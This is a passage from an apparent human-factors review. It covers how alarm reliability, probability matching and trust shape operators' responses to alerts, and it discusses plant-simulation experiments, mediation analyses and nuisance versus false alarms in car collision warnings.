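Out of 100 alerts with a PPV of 70%, 70 are true and 30 are false. An operator who matches that rate by answering 70 alerts at random will answer about 49 true alerts and 21 false ones, and ignore the other 21 true alerts and 9 false ones. They are right in 49 + 9 = 58 cases (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), while an operator who answers every alert is right in 70. Compared with answering every alert, matching avoids 9 needless responses but leaves 21 real events unanswered.

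| PPV | Best extreme policy | Right with that policy | Right with matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore all | 90% | 82% |
| 30% | Ignore all | 70% | 58% |
| 50% | Either | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | Answer all | 70% | 58% |
| 90% | Answer all | 90% | 82% |

The loss peaks at 12.5 percentage points, at PPVs of 25% and 75%. A loss this small is hard to notice from experience, especially if nobody records which responses were correct.

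These percentages weight both errors equally, but matching is no better when one error is worse than the other. Alerts picked at random contain the same mix of true and false ones as the alerts left over, so if the first 70 are worth answering, the other 30 are too. Answering all of them or none is therefore best, unless the PPV is exactly at the cut-off set by how bad each error is, in which case the number answered makes no difference.

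### Averages that look like matching

The best-known evidence for matching comes from *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, an experiment in which 138 students heard alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rates to the share of true alarms, and about 10% used an all-or-none strategy. Because these two groups include every student, the matching group may contain some who answered only some of the alarms but didn't match very closely.

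In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation behind the paper, Bliss (1993) reports that the importance of the alarm and the difficulty of the students' main task had modest but significant effects on response rates, in addition to the effect of the share of true alarms. The alarms ranged from a green light with a low-urgency cockpit sound to a red light with a high-urgency one.

Manzey and colleagues looked more closely at individuals, in four experiments with 256 participants. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They used mental arithmetic to work out orders for chemicals while containers of the finished product passed through a control station. A red light meant the alarm system had classified a container as faulty, and a green light meant it had detected no fault. The students had five seconds to click a "rework" button or let the container pass, and they couldn't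 inspect it.

The system detected 80% of faulty containers and gave a false alarm for 40% of good ones. The five groups used the same system but had different base rates of faulty containers, from 5% to 81%, which produced PPVs from 0.1 to 0.9. A correct decision about a container earned two points, and either kind of error lost two. Each correct order earned 1.5 points. Students first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision, and then saw a table of the system's actual hits and errors. They got no feedback after that.

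By the second block of 100 containers, students answered about 16% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and nearly all of them at 0.7 and 0.9. At PPVs of 0.5 and below, the group averages looked like almost perfect probability matching, but 35 of the 56 students were extreme responders, which Manzey and colleagues defined as answering or ignoring at least 90% of alarms.

| PPV | Students | Ignored nearly all | Answered some | Answered nearly all | Average response rate of those who answered some |
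|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 66% |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 21 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 84% (at 0.7) |

At PPVs of 0.5 or less, 16 of the 35 students ignored over 90% of alarms, an extreme cry-wolf effect. Students in the group with a PPV of 0.1 answered 16% of alarms on average, but hardly any of them answered at close to that rate. One student who answered nearly every alarm accounts for about half of that average.

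Even the students who answered some alarms didn't match the PPV closely, since their average response rates were above it at every level. Manzey and colleagues treat the rate at a PPV of 0.3 as consistent with matching because it didn't differ significantly from the PPV. But those students answered 47% of alarms when only 30% were true, and with five people a statistical test would miss all but a large difference. Their choices also reduced their accuracy, since answering 47% of these alarms at random gives the right decision about 51% of the time, compared with 70% for ignoring them all.

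The share of people who respond extremely seems to vary a lot between experiments. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2003 paper in which Bliss reviewed his own studies, with PPVs between 0.50 and 0.75. Extreme responders made up at most 12% of participants when people could check alarms, but as many as 52% when they couldn't.

The students in the plant simulation mostly did what the green lights indicated. In the three groups with the highest NPVs, every student let nearly all the green-light containers pass, even though between half and nine-tenths of their alarms were false. This is evidence against the idea that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance, but it isn't strong, because the groups with the most false alarms also had the most accurate green lights.

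In the group with a PPV of 0.9, faults were so common that 59% of green lights were wrong. The best policy was to rework every container regardless of the light, but only two of the ten students reworked nearly all the containers that got a green light.

### What changes when people can check

In the second experiment, 80 students did the same tasks but could also cross-check any container by opening a heat image of it. A check always revealed the container's true state but took about eight seconds, during which the student couldn't work on orders. The third experiment had 60 students and lengthened each check to about 14 seconds. The fourth, also with 60 students, added a third task in which they opened and closed valves in sequence to replace coolant. The table gives the most common response to alarms in each experiment.

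| PPV | No checks possible | Eight-second check | 14-second check | Checks plus a third task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ignore | Check | Check | Ignore |
| 0.3 | Ignore all or answer some | Check | Check | Check |
| 0.5 | Answer some | Check | Check | Check |
| 0.7 | Answer | Check | Check | Answer |
| 0.9 | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |

Being able to check alarms almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect in the second experiment. Of the 32 students with a PPV of 0.1 or 0.3, only two ignored more than half of their alarms, and none ignored 90%. Students went on checking nearly every alarm even when nine in ten were false, contrary to what Manzey and colleagues had expected.

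As a result, the students with the least reliable alarms made the most accurate decisions about them. Students responded correctly to 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and 95% at 0.3, but only 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9. The group at 0.9 would have done slightly better by answering every alarm without checking.

Manzey and colleagues call the behaviour at low PPVs "over-checking", because it took time from the other task. Students with PPVs of 0.5 or less completed about 61 orders per block, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. We can estimate from the scoring whether the checks were worthwhile. The 14 lost orders would have earned 21 points, and these groups had between 42 and 53 alarms per block, so students lost a little under half a point per alarm by checking. A wrong decision left a student four points worse off than a right one. Before subtracting the loss from checking, a check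 was therefore worth about 0.4 points more than ignoring the alarm if the alarm had a one in ten chance of being true, and 1.2 points more if it had a three in ten chance.

By this estimate, checking was clearly worthwhile at a PPV of 0.3, while at 0.1 its benefits and drawbacks were roughly equal. The estimate is crude because it compares different groups of students, but it suggests that any over-checking was mild.

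It is more puzzling that the students checked far fewer alarms at a PPV of 0.9 than at 0.1, since a check was worth 0.4 points at both. At 0.9, when one alarm in ten was false, the most common response was to act on the alarm without checking. The students would accept a 10% chance of reworking a good container but not a 10% chance of passing a faulty one, even though both mistakes carried the same penalty.

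Students who could check were also very sensitive to misses. They checked almost none of the green lights when 98% were correct, but about 40% of them when 93% were correct. The same drop in NPV made no visible difference in the first experiment, where students could only trust a green light or rework the container.

Making checks slower in the third experiment had little effect. Students checked somewhat fewer alarms in every group, but the pattern stayed the same, and only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of their alarms. The extra time discouraged checks of green lights more than checks of alarms.

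The third task made much more difference. Students now ignored most alarms at a PPV of 0.1, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. At a PPV of 0.7, they answered most alarms without checking. When 93% of green lights were correct, they checked only about 9% of them, down from about 40%. A gauge beside the alarm may prevent the cry-wolf effect only while the operator has time to look at it. Similarly, the drone pilots with alarm-prone systems missed failures when they were busy but not when they were free.

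Checking and answering alarms were probably both more attractive in the simulation than they would be at work. A check always showed whether the alarm was real, which an ambiguous gauge at work might not. Answering an alarm took only a couple of clicks, whereas in a real plant it might mean stopping production. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated how readily people comply with high-PPV alarms for this reason.

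### Is ignoring alarms a mistake?

With these payoffs, students who couldn't check did best to ignore every alarm whenever the PPV was below 0.5. At a PPV of 0.1, only five containers in 100 were faulty. A student who let them all pass was right about 95, while one who followed the lights was right about 61. Students with PPVs of 0.5 or less also completed more orders than the others because they spent less time responding to alarms.

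This depends on the payoffs. If passing a faulty container were more than nine times as bad as reworking a good one, the best policy at a PPV of 0.1 would be to answer every alarm, and the seven students who ignored nearly all of theirs would be making a serious mistake. Most industrial alarms probably have payoffs more like these, because a missed fault can injure people and a needless response usually can't.

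Operators outside the laboratory also rarely know exactly how the harms of the two errors compare. Manzey and colleagues therefore recommend clear, binding instructions to answer every alarm where a miss would be much the worse error and nobody can check whether the alarm is true. Their example is the collision-avoidance system on airliners, whose alarms pilots usually have to obey. Such a rule lets people who can weigh the harms in advance make the decision, instead of an operator who has just dealt with six false alarms. It can't guarantee a quick response, though.

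Where nobody can check an alarm and the PPV is above 0.5, they suggest automating the response, because people would answer nearly every alarm anyway. Whether this is good advice also depends on the payoffs. If the response is to shut down a power station, a PPV of 0.6 may be much too low to justify automating it.

Another option is a likelihood alarm system, which gives the operator more information by using different signals for events that are more and less likely to be real. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), who studied these systems in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, argue that operators of ordinary two-state systems either ignore alarms, which harms safety, or cross-check all of them, which reduces productivity. With graded signals, an operator can answer the likely alarms at once and check only the doubtful ones. Manzey and colleagues report that these systems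 significantly improve decisions when people have no other information.

### Why people answer only some alarms

Psychologists studied probability matching long before anyone applied it to alarms. In a typical experiment, people repeatedly predict which of two outcomes will come next, such as green, which occurs 75% of the time, or red, which occurs 25% of the time. Always predicting green gives the most correct answers, but many people instead predict green about 75% of the time and red about 25% (Koehler and James, 2009, *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*).

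One explanation is that people are looking for a pattern. Someone who suspects that red follows every third green has to predict red sometimes, and will do very well if the pattern is real. The psychologists Gaissmaier and Schooler have argued that, for this reason, matching may be "smart". False alarms outside the laboratory often have patterns, as the West African air traffic controllers had learnt.

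But a search for patterns can't explain much of what happened in the plant simulation. The alarms came in random order, and students got no feedback after the practice block, so they couldn't test any pattern they thought they had found. People in prediction experiments also match at similar rates whether or not there could be a pattern.

Koehler and James suggest a simpler mental shortcut. When people think about the next ten alarms, they expect seven to be true and three false. Answering seven seems to fit this expectation, and it takes further thought to see that answering all ten is better. Newell, Koehler and colleagues (2012) report in *Probability matching in risky choice* that people still match even when, like the plant students, they have all the information they need before their first choice. People match less when the better strategy comes to mind as easily as matching does.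 If the same is true of alarms, explaining both policies to operators might be enough to change what some of them do. However, the shortcut doesn't explain why the plant students answered a larger share of alarms than the PPV.

Researchers still disagree about whether matching is a sophisticated response to uncertainty or a basic flaw in human judgement, as Koehler and James discuss in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*. Matching is rational in some situations. *Competitive Search with a Faulty Satnav (GPS)* (2026) analyses a search game with an unreliable pointer in which matching is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. The paper also cites work on ants, where the share of a colony foraging at each place should be proportional to the chance of finding food there. Neither argument applies to an operator answering alarms alone, who has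 no rivals and no colony.

Another possibility is that students who answered some alarms were hedging. Manzey and colleagues think they were compromising between doing well on both tasks and taking the alarms seriously. In each block at a PPV of 0.1, about four of the 42 alarms were true. Answering a random fifth of the alarms, rather than ignoring them all, gave a student about a 59% chance of catching at least one true alarm, but meant seven or eight needless responses. This loses points on average, but it might appeal to someone who would hate to catch nothing.

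People may also be reluctant to ignore an alarm. This would explain why so many students answered more alarms than matching would require, and why those who could check alarms did so even when nine in ten were false. They might have been afraid of missing a fault, or uncomfortable going against the system, whatever it indicated.

Günzler and Manzey (2013), in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, tried to separate these two motives with a low-risk monitoring task and a neutrally named "assistant system". The system's cues were correct 90% of the time for one group and 10% of the time for the other. The 10% group put a lot of effort into checking, while the 90% group didn't. This was almost exactly what happened in the earlier experiment, which used a riskier task and an "alarm system". They conclude that people have a general commission bias, in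 which they mind a mistake less if they made it by following the system than by contradicting it.

Students' responses to green lights in the first plant experiment fit this explanation better than fear of a miss. Most students with an NPV of 0.41 let containers pass on a green light, although more than half of those containers were faulty. But letting a container pass was also the least work, so they may just have been busy with their orders. In the second experiment, students checked 40% of green lights even though 93% were correct. They would have had no reason to do this if they only wanted to follow the system, so this result fits fear of a miss better. Wiczorek and Meyer also found that making the story less dangerous reduced checking with an alarm-prone system. Both motives probably play some part, and the experiments don't show which is stronger.

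Operators who have their own evidence face a harder problem than the plant students, because they have to decide how much weight to give the system when it disagrees with that evidence. *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compared the decisions of 127 people with those of an ideal user of the same aid. People always did worse than the ideal. The gap was widest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when people had the most to gain from following the aid.

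## Whether trust explains the change in behaviour

The usual explanation for the cry-wolf effect is a loss of trust. A false alarm lowers the operator's trust in the system, so they answer the next alert late or not at all. Misses should likewise make people less willing to trust the system's silence. This explanation requires both that errors lower trust and that lower trust changes behaviour.

The plant simulation suggests a simpler explanation than trust. When most alarms were false, students who couldn't check them did best by ignoring them, whether or not they trusted the system. They needed only a rough idea of the PPV and the payoffs to make that choice.

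Both explanations predict that people will answer fewer alarms when more of them are false, but the remedies differ. If low trust is the cause, a designer might restore trust by explaining why the errors happen. If people are acting on the PPV, explaining the errors will help only if people have misjudged the PPV. Otherwise, the designer has to make the alerts more accurate or easier to check.

### What a mediation analysis can show

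Researchers test whether trust explains the change in behaviour by asking whether it is a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another. Suppose an experimenter gives one group a system with more false alarms than another group's. The first group rates its trust 2 points lower on a ten-point scale, and its response rate to alerts is 25 percentage points lower. Suppose also that, among people who used the same system, each one-point drop in trust rating went with a response rate 4 percentage points lower. The estimated effect through trust is then 2 × 4 = 8 percentage points. The other 17 are called the "direct" effect, which means only that the trust ratings don't account for them.

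The weak part of this calculation is the link between trust and behaviour. The experimenter randomly assigns who gets more false alarms, so a difference in trust between the groups is probably an effect of the false alarms. But trust itself is not randomly assigned, so something else may affect both trust and behaviour. For example, people who noticed more of the false alarms may have a lower estimate of the system's PPV, and so both trust it less and answer fewer alerts. Trust would then seem to change behaviour even if it had no influence.

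The timing of questions about trust also matters. Someone who has ignored alarms for an hour may say afterwards that they didn't trust the system, because that would explain what they did. Asking about trust before measuring behaviour avoids this problem, but it doesn't remove the influence of beliefs about the PPV.

The analysis can also miss a real effect. A single question with five possible answers is a crude measure of trust, and random error in the answers weakens their correlation with behaviour. In a small experiment, a finding of "no mediation" may therefore mean only that the effect was too small to detect.

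Experimenters could try to change trust directly, for example by telling half the participants that experts think highly of the system. But this would probably also raise those participants' estimate of the PPV, and it is hard to think of a way to change one without the other.

### Alarms that nobody could check

*Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010) reports a test of the trust explanation with 56 people. This appears to be the same experiment as the first plant experiment by Manzey and colleagues, because the alarm system, payments and number of participants match. The PPV ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and participants could not check the alarms.

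After the practice block, participants filled in a table with how many correct and wrong alarms and silences they had experienced. The researchers calculated each person's perceived PPV from these numbers. Participants also rated their trust in the alarms by marking a 20-centimetre scale. They gave these ratings before the block of trials in which the researchers counted their responses, so those responses can't have influenced the ratings.

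People estimated the positive predictive value (PPV) fairly well, although they underestimated it at 0.7 and 0.9 and overestimated it at 0.1. Their estimates correlated at 0.65 with their response rate. Trust correlated at only 0.35 with response rate and 0.30 with perceived PPV, and the mediation analysis found no effect through trust.

The three correlations allow a rough estimate of any such effect. Among people with the same perceived PPV, the standardised link between trust and responses is about 0.17. The effect through trust is therefore about 0.30 × 0.17 = 0.05, or 8% of the total of 0.65. With only 56 people, the true share could be anything from zero to about a quarter, so trust may have played a minor part.

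Unexpectedly, trust ratings were lowest at a PPV of 0.5, higher at 0.1 and 0.3, and much higher at 0.7 and 0.9. Between 0.1 and 0.5, trust fell while the response rate rose from about 16% to about half. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people were rating how predictable the alarms were. It is easier to predict whether the next alarm will be false when nine in ten are false than when half are.

This pattern counts against the trust explanation, but it also makes the test less convincing. A linear analysis will underestimate the role of a variable that falls and then rises. And if participants took "trust" to mean that they knew how reliable an alarm was, the ratings didn't measure the attitude that the theories describe. The researchers add that people normally come to trust a system partly by learning how it works, and those who can't compare alarms with the raw data have little chance to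 do so.

According to Wiczorek and Manzey, Bustamante (2009) also found little evidence that trust mediated the effect of an alarm system's characteristics on responses. He used structural equation models, which estimate several links between variables at once. Wiczorek and Manzey also cite studies that found a close relationship between trust and responses, including a driving study by Lees and Lee (2007). This is weaker evidence than mediation that trust explains the responses, because people's beliefs about the PPV (the share of alarms that are correct) could affect both.

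### Choice and risk

Other experiments have found that trust mediates some effects of errors. In one, reported in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2015), 44 people flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a signalling system that was 90% or 60% reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. The researchers measured trust halfway through the session, because a cause has to come before its effect. Chancey had noted in an earlier thesis of the same name that several studies taking this precaution had failed to confirm that trust was a mediator.

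Trust partly explained why people agreed more often with the more reliable system, but not why their response times differed. It also didn't mediate the effect of error type (false alarms or misses) on either agreement or response time. Trust may therefore help explain why people use a less reliable system less, but not why they respond differently to two equally reliable systems that make different types of error.

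Chancey and Handley propose that trust mediates behaviour only when the operator faces an obvious choice about whether to depend on the system and there is some risk. They tested this with 88 people who did a flight task and a signalling task, half under high risk and half under low risk. Participants rated three aspects of trust from Lee and See's theory: performance (how well the system does its job), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it).

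False alarms affected compliance but not reliance, and misses affected reliance but not compliance. Dixon and colleagues did not find this clean separation in their tracking experiment. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but a Bayesian analysis favoured the conclusion that it did not mediate the effect of misses on reliance. Such an analysis can provide evidence that an effect is absent as well as evidence that it is present.

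The condition about choice may explain the difference. When an alert sounds, the operator has to decide whether to act on it, and may ask themselves whether they trust it. Nothing prompts such a decision when no alert sounds, so after a few misses an operator might begin to glance at the gauge more often without deciding to.

In the high-risk group, ratings of purpose mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, and ratings of process mediated an effect of false alarms on reliance. Neither result appeared in the low-risk group. False alarms had no detectable effect on reliance overall, but they could still have affected it through trust if a second effect in the opposite direction cancelled this one out, or if the effect through trust was too small to show up in the total.

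Risk might explain why these findings differ from those of the plant simulation, where participants risked only part of a bonus of at most €8. But each risk group had only 44 people, divided between the two kinds of system. An effect that is significant in one small group and not in another may be about the same size in both. Running the plant simulation with higher stakes, to see whether trust then predicts responses, would be a better test.

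The two sets of results also depend on what counts as trust. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016), a dissertation on the same experiment, reports that false alarms affected behaviour through a sequence of the three ratings, starting with performance. Believing that a system performs well is very close to believing that its alerts are usually correct. In the plant simulation, Wiczorek and Manzey treated the second belief as an alternative to trust. If they had counted it as part of trust, their correlation of 0.65 would have been strong evidence for the trust explanation.

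Saying which belief or feeling predicts behaviour is safer than arguing about whether "trust" does. People's estimates of how often alerts are correct predict compliance well. There is less evidence that a feeling of trust improves the prediction much beyond those estimates, and that evidence comes mainly from people facing high risk.

### One trust or several

If trust explains the change in behaviour, people may have a single level of trust in the whole system, or they may have separate "trust in signals" and "trust in nonsignals". If there are two kinds, false alarms would reduce compliance by lowering trust in signals, and misses would reduce reliance by lowering trust in nonsignals.

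Rice's experiment found that more than one process drives compliance and reliance, but it plotted behaviour and can't identify those processes. They could be two kinds of trust, or two estimates of how often the system is right, one for when it alerts and one for when it stays silent. Trust could also drive compliance while something else drives reliance.

Chancey and Handley favour a view like the last of these, concluding that the difference between compliance and reliance does not reflect two types of trust, because misses reduced reliance but not by changing trust. The dissertation reaches the same conclusion because it found that the miss rate did not affect reliance through performance, process or purpose.

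However, their participants rated trust in the signalling system as a whole on those three aspects, and not trust in its alerts and its silence separately. Someone could trust a system in general and still distrust its silence. The result is good evidence that general trust doesn't explain how misses affect reliance, but trust in silence still might.

A direct test would need separate ratings of trust in alerts and in silence, and measures of compliance and reliance. If there are two kinds of trust, trust in alerts should predict compliance better than it predicts reliance, and the reverse should hold for trust in silence. Wiczorek and Manzey collected trust ratings for the whole system, for alarms and for the absence of an alarm, but analysed only the ratings for alarms.

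Reliance can also change without any kind of trust being involved. An operator who notices that there is more often a problem when the system is silent has a reason to check more often, whatever they feel about the system.

### When ratings and behaviour move apart

If trust controls behaviour, a change in one should usually come with a change in the other. Several experiments have found that it doesn't.

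*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, by Knocton and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 70 participants searched sonar images for mines while a system drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. The experiment compared two equally reliable settings of the system, one of which gave twice as many false alarms as the other. The researchers told half of the participants how many false alarms to expect at each setting.

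People who had this information trusted the system more, but the number of false alarms had no detectable effect on trust in either group. However, people without the information were more willing to report a mine when the system gave more false alarms, while the informed group's behaviour hardly changed.

The uninformed group's behaviour looks like the opposite of a cry-wolf effect, but the number of boxes can explain it. The system drew 45 boxes per 100 images at one setting and 57 at the other, so someone who accepted the same share of boxes at both settings would report more mines at the second without any change in compliance. Participants also got no feedback during these trials, so they may not have known which boxes were false alarms. This could explain why trust did not fall.

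The effect of the information is harder to explain. The script gave a false-alarm rate of 12% or 24% "of the trials", but these were percentages of the images without a mine, which were only half of the total. Anyone who took the script literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as the system gave, yet the informed group still trusted it more. The script also described the setting as the commander's choice and explained that it affected how many mines the system would find. Knowing why the system made errors may have mattered more than knowing how many to expect.

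Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested a related theory that people use a system when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Eighty students judged from the length of a bar whether a product was faulty. They had a d′ of about 1.8 on their own. Half then got help from a system that was better than they were (d′ of 2.6), and half from one that was worse (d′ of 1.05).

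The students trusted the better system about as much as they trusted their own judgement, although it was far more accurate. They trusted the worse system less than themselves but used it anyway, and their d′ fell to about 1.6. Self-confidence didn't predict how much anyone used either system. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the system as a teammate and feel that both should contribute, even if one is much better at the task.

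Feedback changed behaviour but not trust. Half of the students were told after each decision whether they had been right, and this group complied with the systems and relied on them more than the other half did. With the better system, feedback raised d′ from 2.0 to 2.5. Average trust in that system was 3.4 out of 5 with feedback and 3.3 without, a difference that was not significant.

Students who trusted the system more after training relied more on its green cues later, with a correlation of 0.31, but they did not comply detectably more with its red cues. Chancey and Handley found the reverse, with trust mattering for compliance and not for reliance. The students saw a green cue whenever the system found no fault, so the absence of an alert may have given them as clear a choice as an alert did. That could explain why trust predicted reliance, but not why it did not predict compliance.

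*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports higher correlations. Students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, with an aid that recommended which way to turn. In the first experiment, with 72 students, the correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for about 20% of the variation in compliance. In the second experiment, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.67 in two groups, which correspond to about 35% and 45% of the variation.

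The students rated their trust at the end, in the same short questionnaire that asked whether they had followed the advice. Some may have made their two answers match, or decided that they must have trusted the aid because they had followed it. The correlations could therefore overstate how much trust influenced compliance.

Compliance also varied in ways that one trust rating per person can't explain. In the first experiment, students followed 82% of correct recommendations to turn right but only 61% of correct recommendations to turn left, which went against the navigation rules they had learnt. In the second, they complied less on harder problems, where the aid made more errors. Pharmer and colleagues attribute this lower compliance to a loss of trust, but they measured trust only once, at the end, so they can't tell whether it was lower on those problems.

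This aid recommended manoeuvres, so the experiments provide little evidence about false alarms and misses in particular. Pharmer and colleagues also describe a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens (2024) of many kinds of automation. Across its studies, people who trusted automation more did not use it significantly more. Changes in reliability affected trust more than twice as much as they affected how much people depended on the automation. Anyone who relies on a survey of trust may therefore overestimate how much behaviour has changed.

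Similar discrepancies appear when people supervise a machine-learning classifier. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) asked 130 people to correct a model that labelled pictures as cats or dogs. Each set of 15 pictures had five errors. For one group, the model confused cats with dogs. For the other, it labelled squirrels and other small animals as cats or dogs because it had no category for them. A yellow border marked every error as a low-confidence decision.

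People whose model failed only on unfamiliar animals rated their understanding of how it worked higher, and they made each correction about half a second faster. But they corrected slightly fewer errors, 4.25 out of five compared with 4.57. The two groups were about equally willing to rely on the model in future. The difference in understanding ratings was small and would not have been significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. The experiment compared two sources of wrong labels rather than false alarms and misses.

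People can notice the same pattern of errors and still disagree about whether a system deserves their trust. In written comments, some participants said they noticed that only the pictures with yellow borders were wrong but checked all 15 anyway, because they still didn't trust the model. Others thought it was reliable because it always flagged its mistakes.

### What "trust cost" can mean

When someone warns that false alarms reduce trust, they may mean that people will rate the system lower, fail to respond to true alerts, or spend more time checking. Any of these can happen without the others.

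Suppose three operators each receive the 963 alerts that the detector in the 10,000-case example produces at its low threshold. Of these alerts, 95 are true.

- The first operator complains about the false alarms and rates their trust at 3 out of 10, but answers every alert promptly.
- The second rates their trust at 7 but ignores a random half of the alerts, and so fails to respond to about 47 real events.
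- The third also gives a rating of 7 and spends two minutes checking each alert. They respond to all 95 events, but the checks take about 32 hours.

A manager who relied on a trust survey would see the first operator as the problem, although false alarms have done the most harm to the second operator's responses and the third operator's workload. To identify the other two, the manager would have to measure how many true alerts people answer, how quickly they answer them, and how long they spend on checks.

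The remedies also differ. The first operator might appreciate an explanation of why the false alarms happen. The second may need a rule requiring an answer to every alert, or alerts with a higher PPV. The third would benefit most from a quicker way to check alerts.

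## False alarms and nuisance alarms in vehicle collision warning

A forward collision warning tracks the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast that distance is shrinking, and it sounds when a crash may be close. If it sounds on an empty road and the driver sees nothing that could explain it, the warning is a false alarm.

Suppose the car ahead slows to turn right. The gap closes quickly, so the system follows its rule and sounds the warning, but the driver can see that the other car will leave the lane in time. This is a nuisance alarm, meaning an alert that has a real, identifiable trigger but that the user does not need.

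Whether a nuisance alarm counts as an error depends on which event the warning is meant to signal. The warning about the turning car is a hit if the event is "the gap is closing too fast", but a false alarm if the event is "there will be a crash unless the driver acts". An engineer who uses the first definition can therefore report a much higher PPV than the driver experiences.

### The same warning for two drivers

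The same warning can be a nuisance to one driver and prevent a crash for another. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary vehicle at 35 mph and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. An attentive driver who takes one second to react needs a warning about 2.3 seconds before impact. A driver who is looking at a phone and takes two seconds to react needs it about 3.3 seconds before impact.

If the warning sounds at 3.3 seconds, the attentive driver hears it a second early and may already have a foot on the brake. If it sounds at 2.3 seconds, it doesn't bother the attentive driver, but the distracted one will hit the vehicle at about 31 mph. A system that monitors only the road can't detect whether the driver is distracted, so designers who want to protect distracted drivers have to accept some nuisance alarms for attentive ones.

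One compromise is a graded warning, which starts gently and becomes more urgent. Song and Wolfe, in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, cite a simulator study in which, when alerts were graded, people trusted them more and responded inappropriately to fewer unnecessary warnings.

Whether a warning counts as a false alarm or a nuisance alarm also depends on the driver. Song and Wolfe point out that drivers may accept a warning as unnecessary if they can think of a plausible reason for it, and treat it as false if they can't. A driver who knows that guardrails on a bend can set off the system will understand a warning that would confuse another driver.

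### Do understandable alarms do less harm?

*The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) compared the two kinds of alarm in a driving simulator. It calls an alarm like the one about the turning car "unnecessary" and uses "nuisance" for alarms the designer did not intend, such as one triggered by a car in the next lane. Both count as nuisance alarms here.

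Sixty-four people aged 20 to 35 drove for about 27 minutes on streets with a 35 mph limit. Sixteen had no warning system, and the other 48 had one of three systems. Half of each group also did a distracting search task on a touchscreen.

Every driver faced the same 17 events. Twelve were harmless, such as a car ahead slowing gently to turn right, or a wide vehicle drifting into the driver's lane and moving back. Four began in much the same way but became dangerous. In the last event, a parked car suddenly pulled out.

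All three systems warned of the five dangerous events. The first gave no other warnings. The second also warned of each harmless event. The third gave 12 extra warnings too, but each came 100 metres before or after a harmless event, so they seemed random.

| | Accurate system | Prone to nuisance alarms | Prone to false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of dangerous events | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Other warnings | 0 | 12 | 12 |
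| PPV for dangerous events | 100% | 29% | 29% |
| Share of other warnings after which drivers braked | – | 82% | 35% |
| Average loss of speed after other warnings | – | 3.35 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

Drivers trusted the system prone to false alarms significantly less than either of the others. They trusted the system prone to nuisance alarms about as much as the accurate one (the difference between 3.8 and 3.3 was not significant). The two faulty systems had the same PPV for dangerous events, so PPV alone can't explain why drivers treated them so differently.

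The braking figures in the table exaggerate the difference in compliance, because nuisance alarms accompanied events that could make drivers brake anyway. Drivers who heard no alarm during these harmless events often braked too, though less often than those who heard one.

The four dangerous events that developed gradually allow a fairer comparison, because all three systems gave the same warnings for them. Drivers who had experienced nuisance alarms braked more often than every other group, including those with the accurate system. Drivers who had experienced false alarms slowed down less than those with either of the other systems and swerved more often, much like drivers with no warnings. Lees and Lee conclude that false alarms reduced compliance, as the cry-wolf effect predicts, while nuisance alarms increased it.

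But distracted drivers took their foot off the accelerator sooner with any of the systems, even the one prone to false alarms, than with none. Attentive drivers reacted sooner with no system than with the accurate one. Lees and Lee suggest that the accurate system may have encouraged people to wait for the alarm, a risk of relying on it too much.

Neither kind of alarm detectably affected how drivers responded when the parked car pulled out. Collisions were rare and spread fairly evenly across the groups, so the experiment doesn't show that nuisance alarms prevent crashes.

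### Why nuisance alarms might help

Lees and Lee think that an alarm with a visible cause maintains drivers' trust even when it is unnecessary because, unlike a random alarm, it helps them understand how the system works.

Another explanation is that the nuisance alarms were useful, because each one sounded two seconds before another vehicle did something that deserved attention. If drivers took the alarm to mean "watch the traffic ahead", all 17 warnings from this system were correct, compared with as few as five of the 17 from the system prone to false alarms. Drivers may therefore have been responding to the positive predictive value (PPV) for an event they cared about, rather than forgiving errors.

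An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people alarms that they understand but that are unrelated to any hazard. For example, researchers could tell drivers that the sensor reacts to metal plates in the road. If understanding matters most, alarms at the plates should reduce compliance elsewhere only slightly.

It is also unclear whether the extra braking was an improvement. Lees and Lee acknowledge that they can't tell whether the drivers became better at recognising danger (an increase in their own sensitivity, d′) or simply braked on weaker evidence. Slowing by 3.35 metres per second, or about 7.5 mph, in response to a harmless event might be prudent, but it might also surprise the driver behind.

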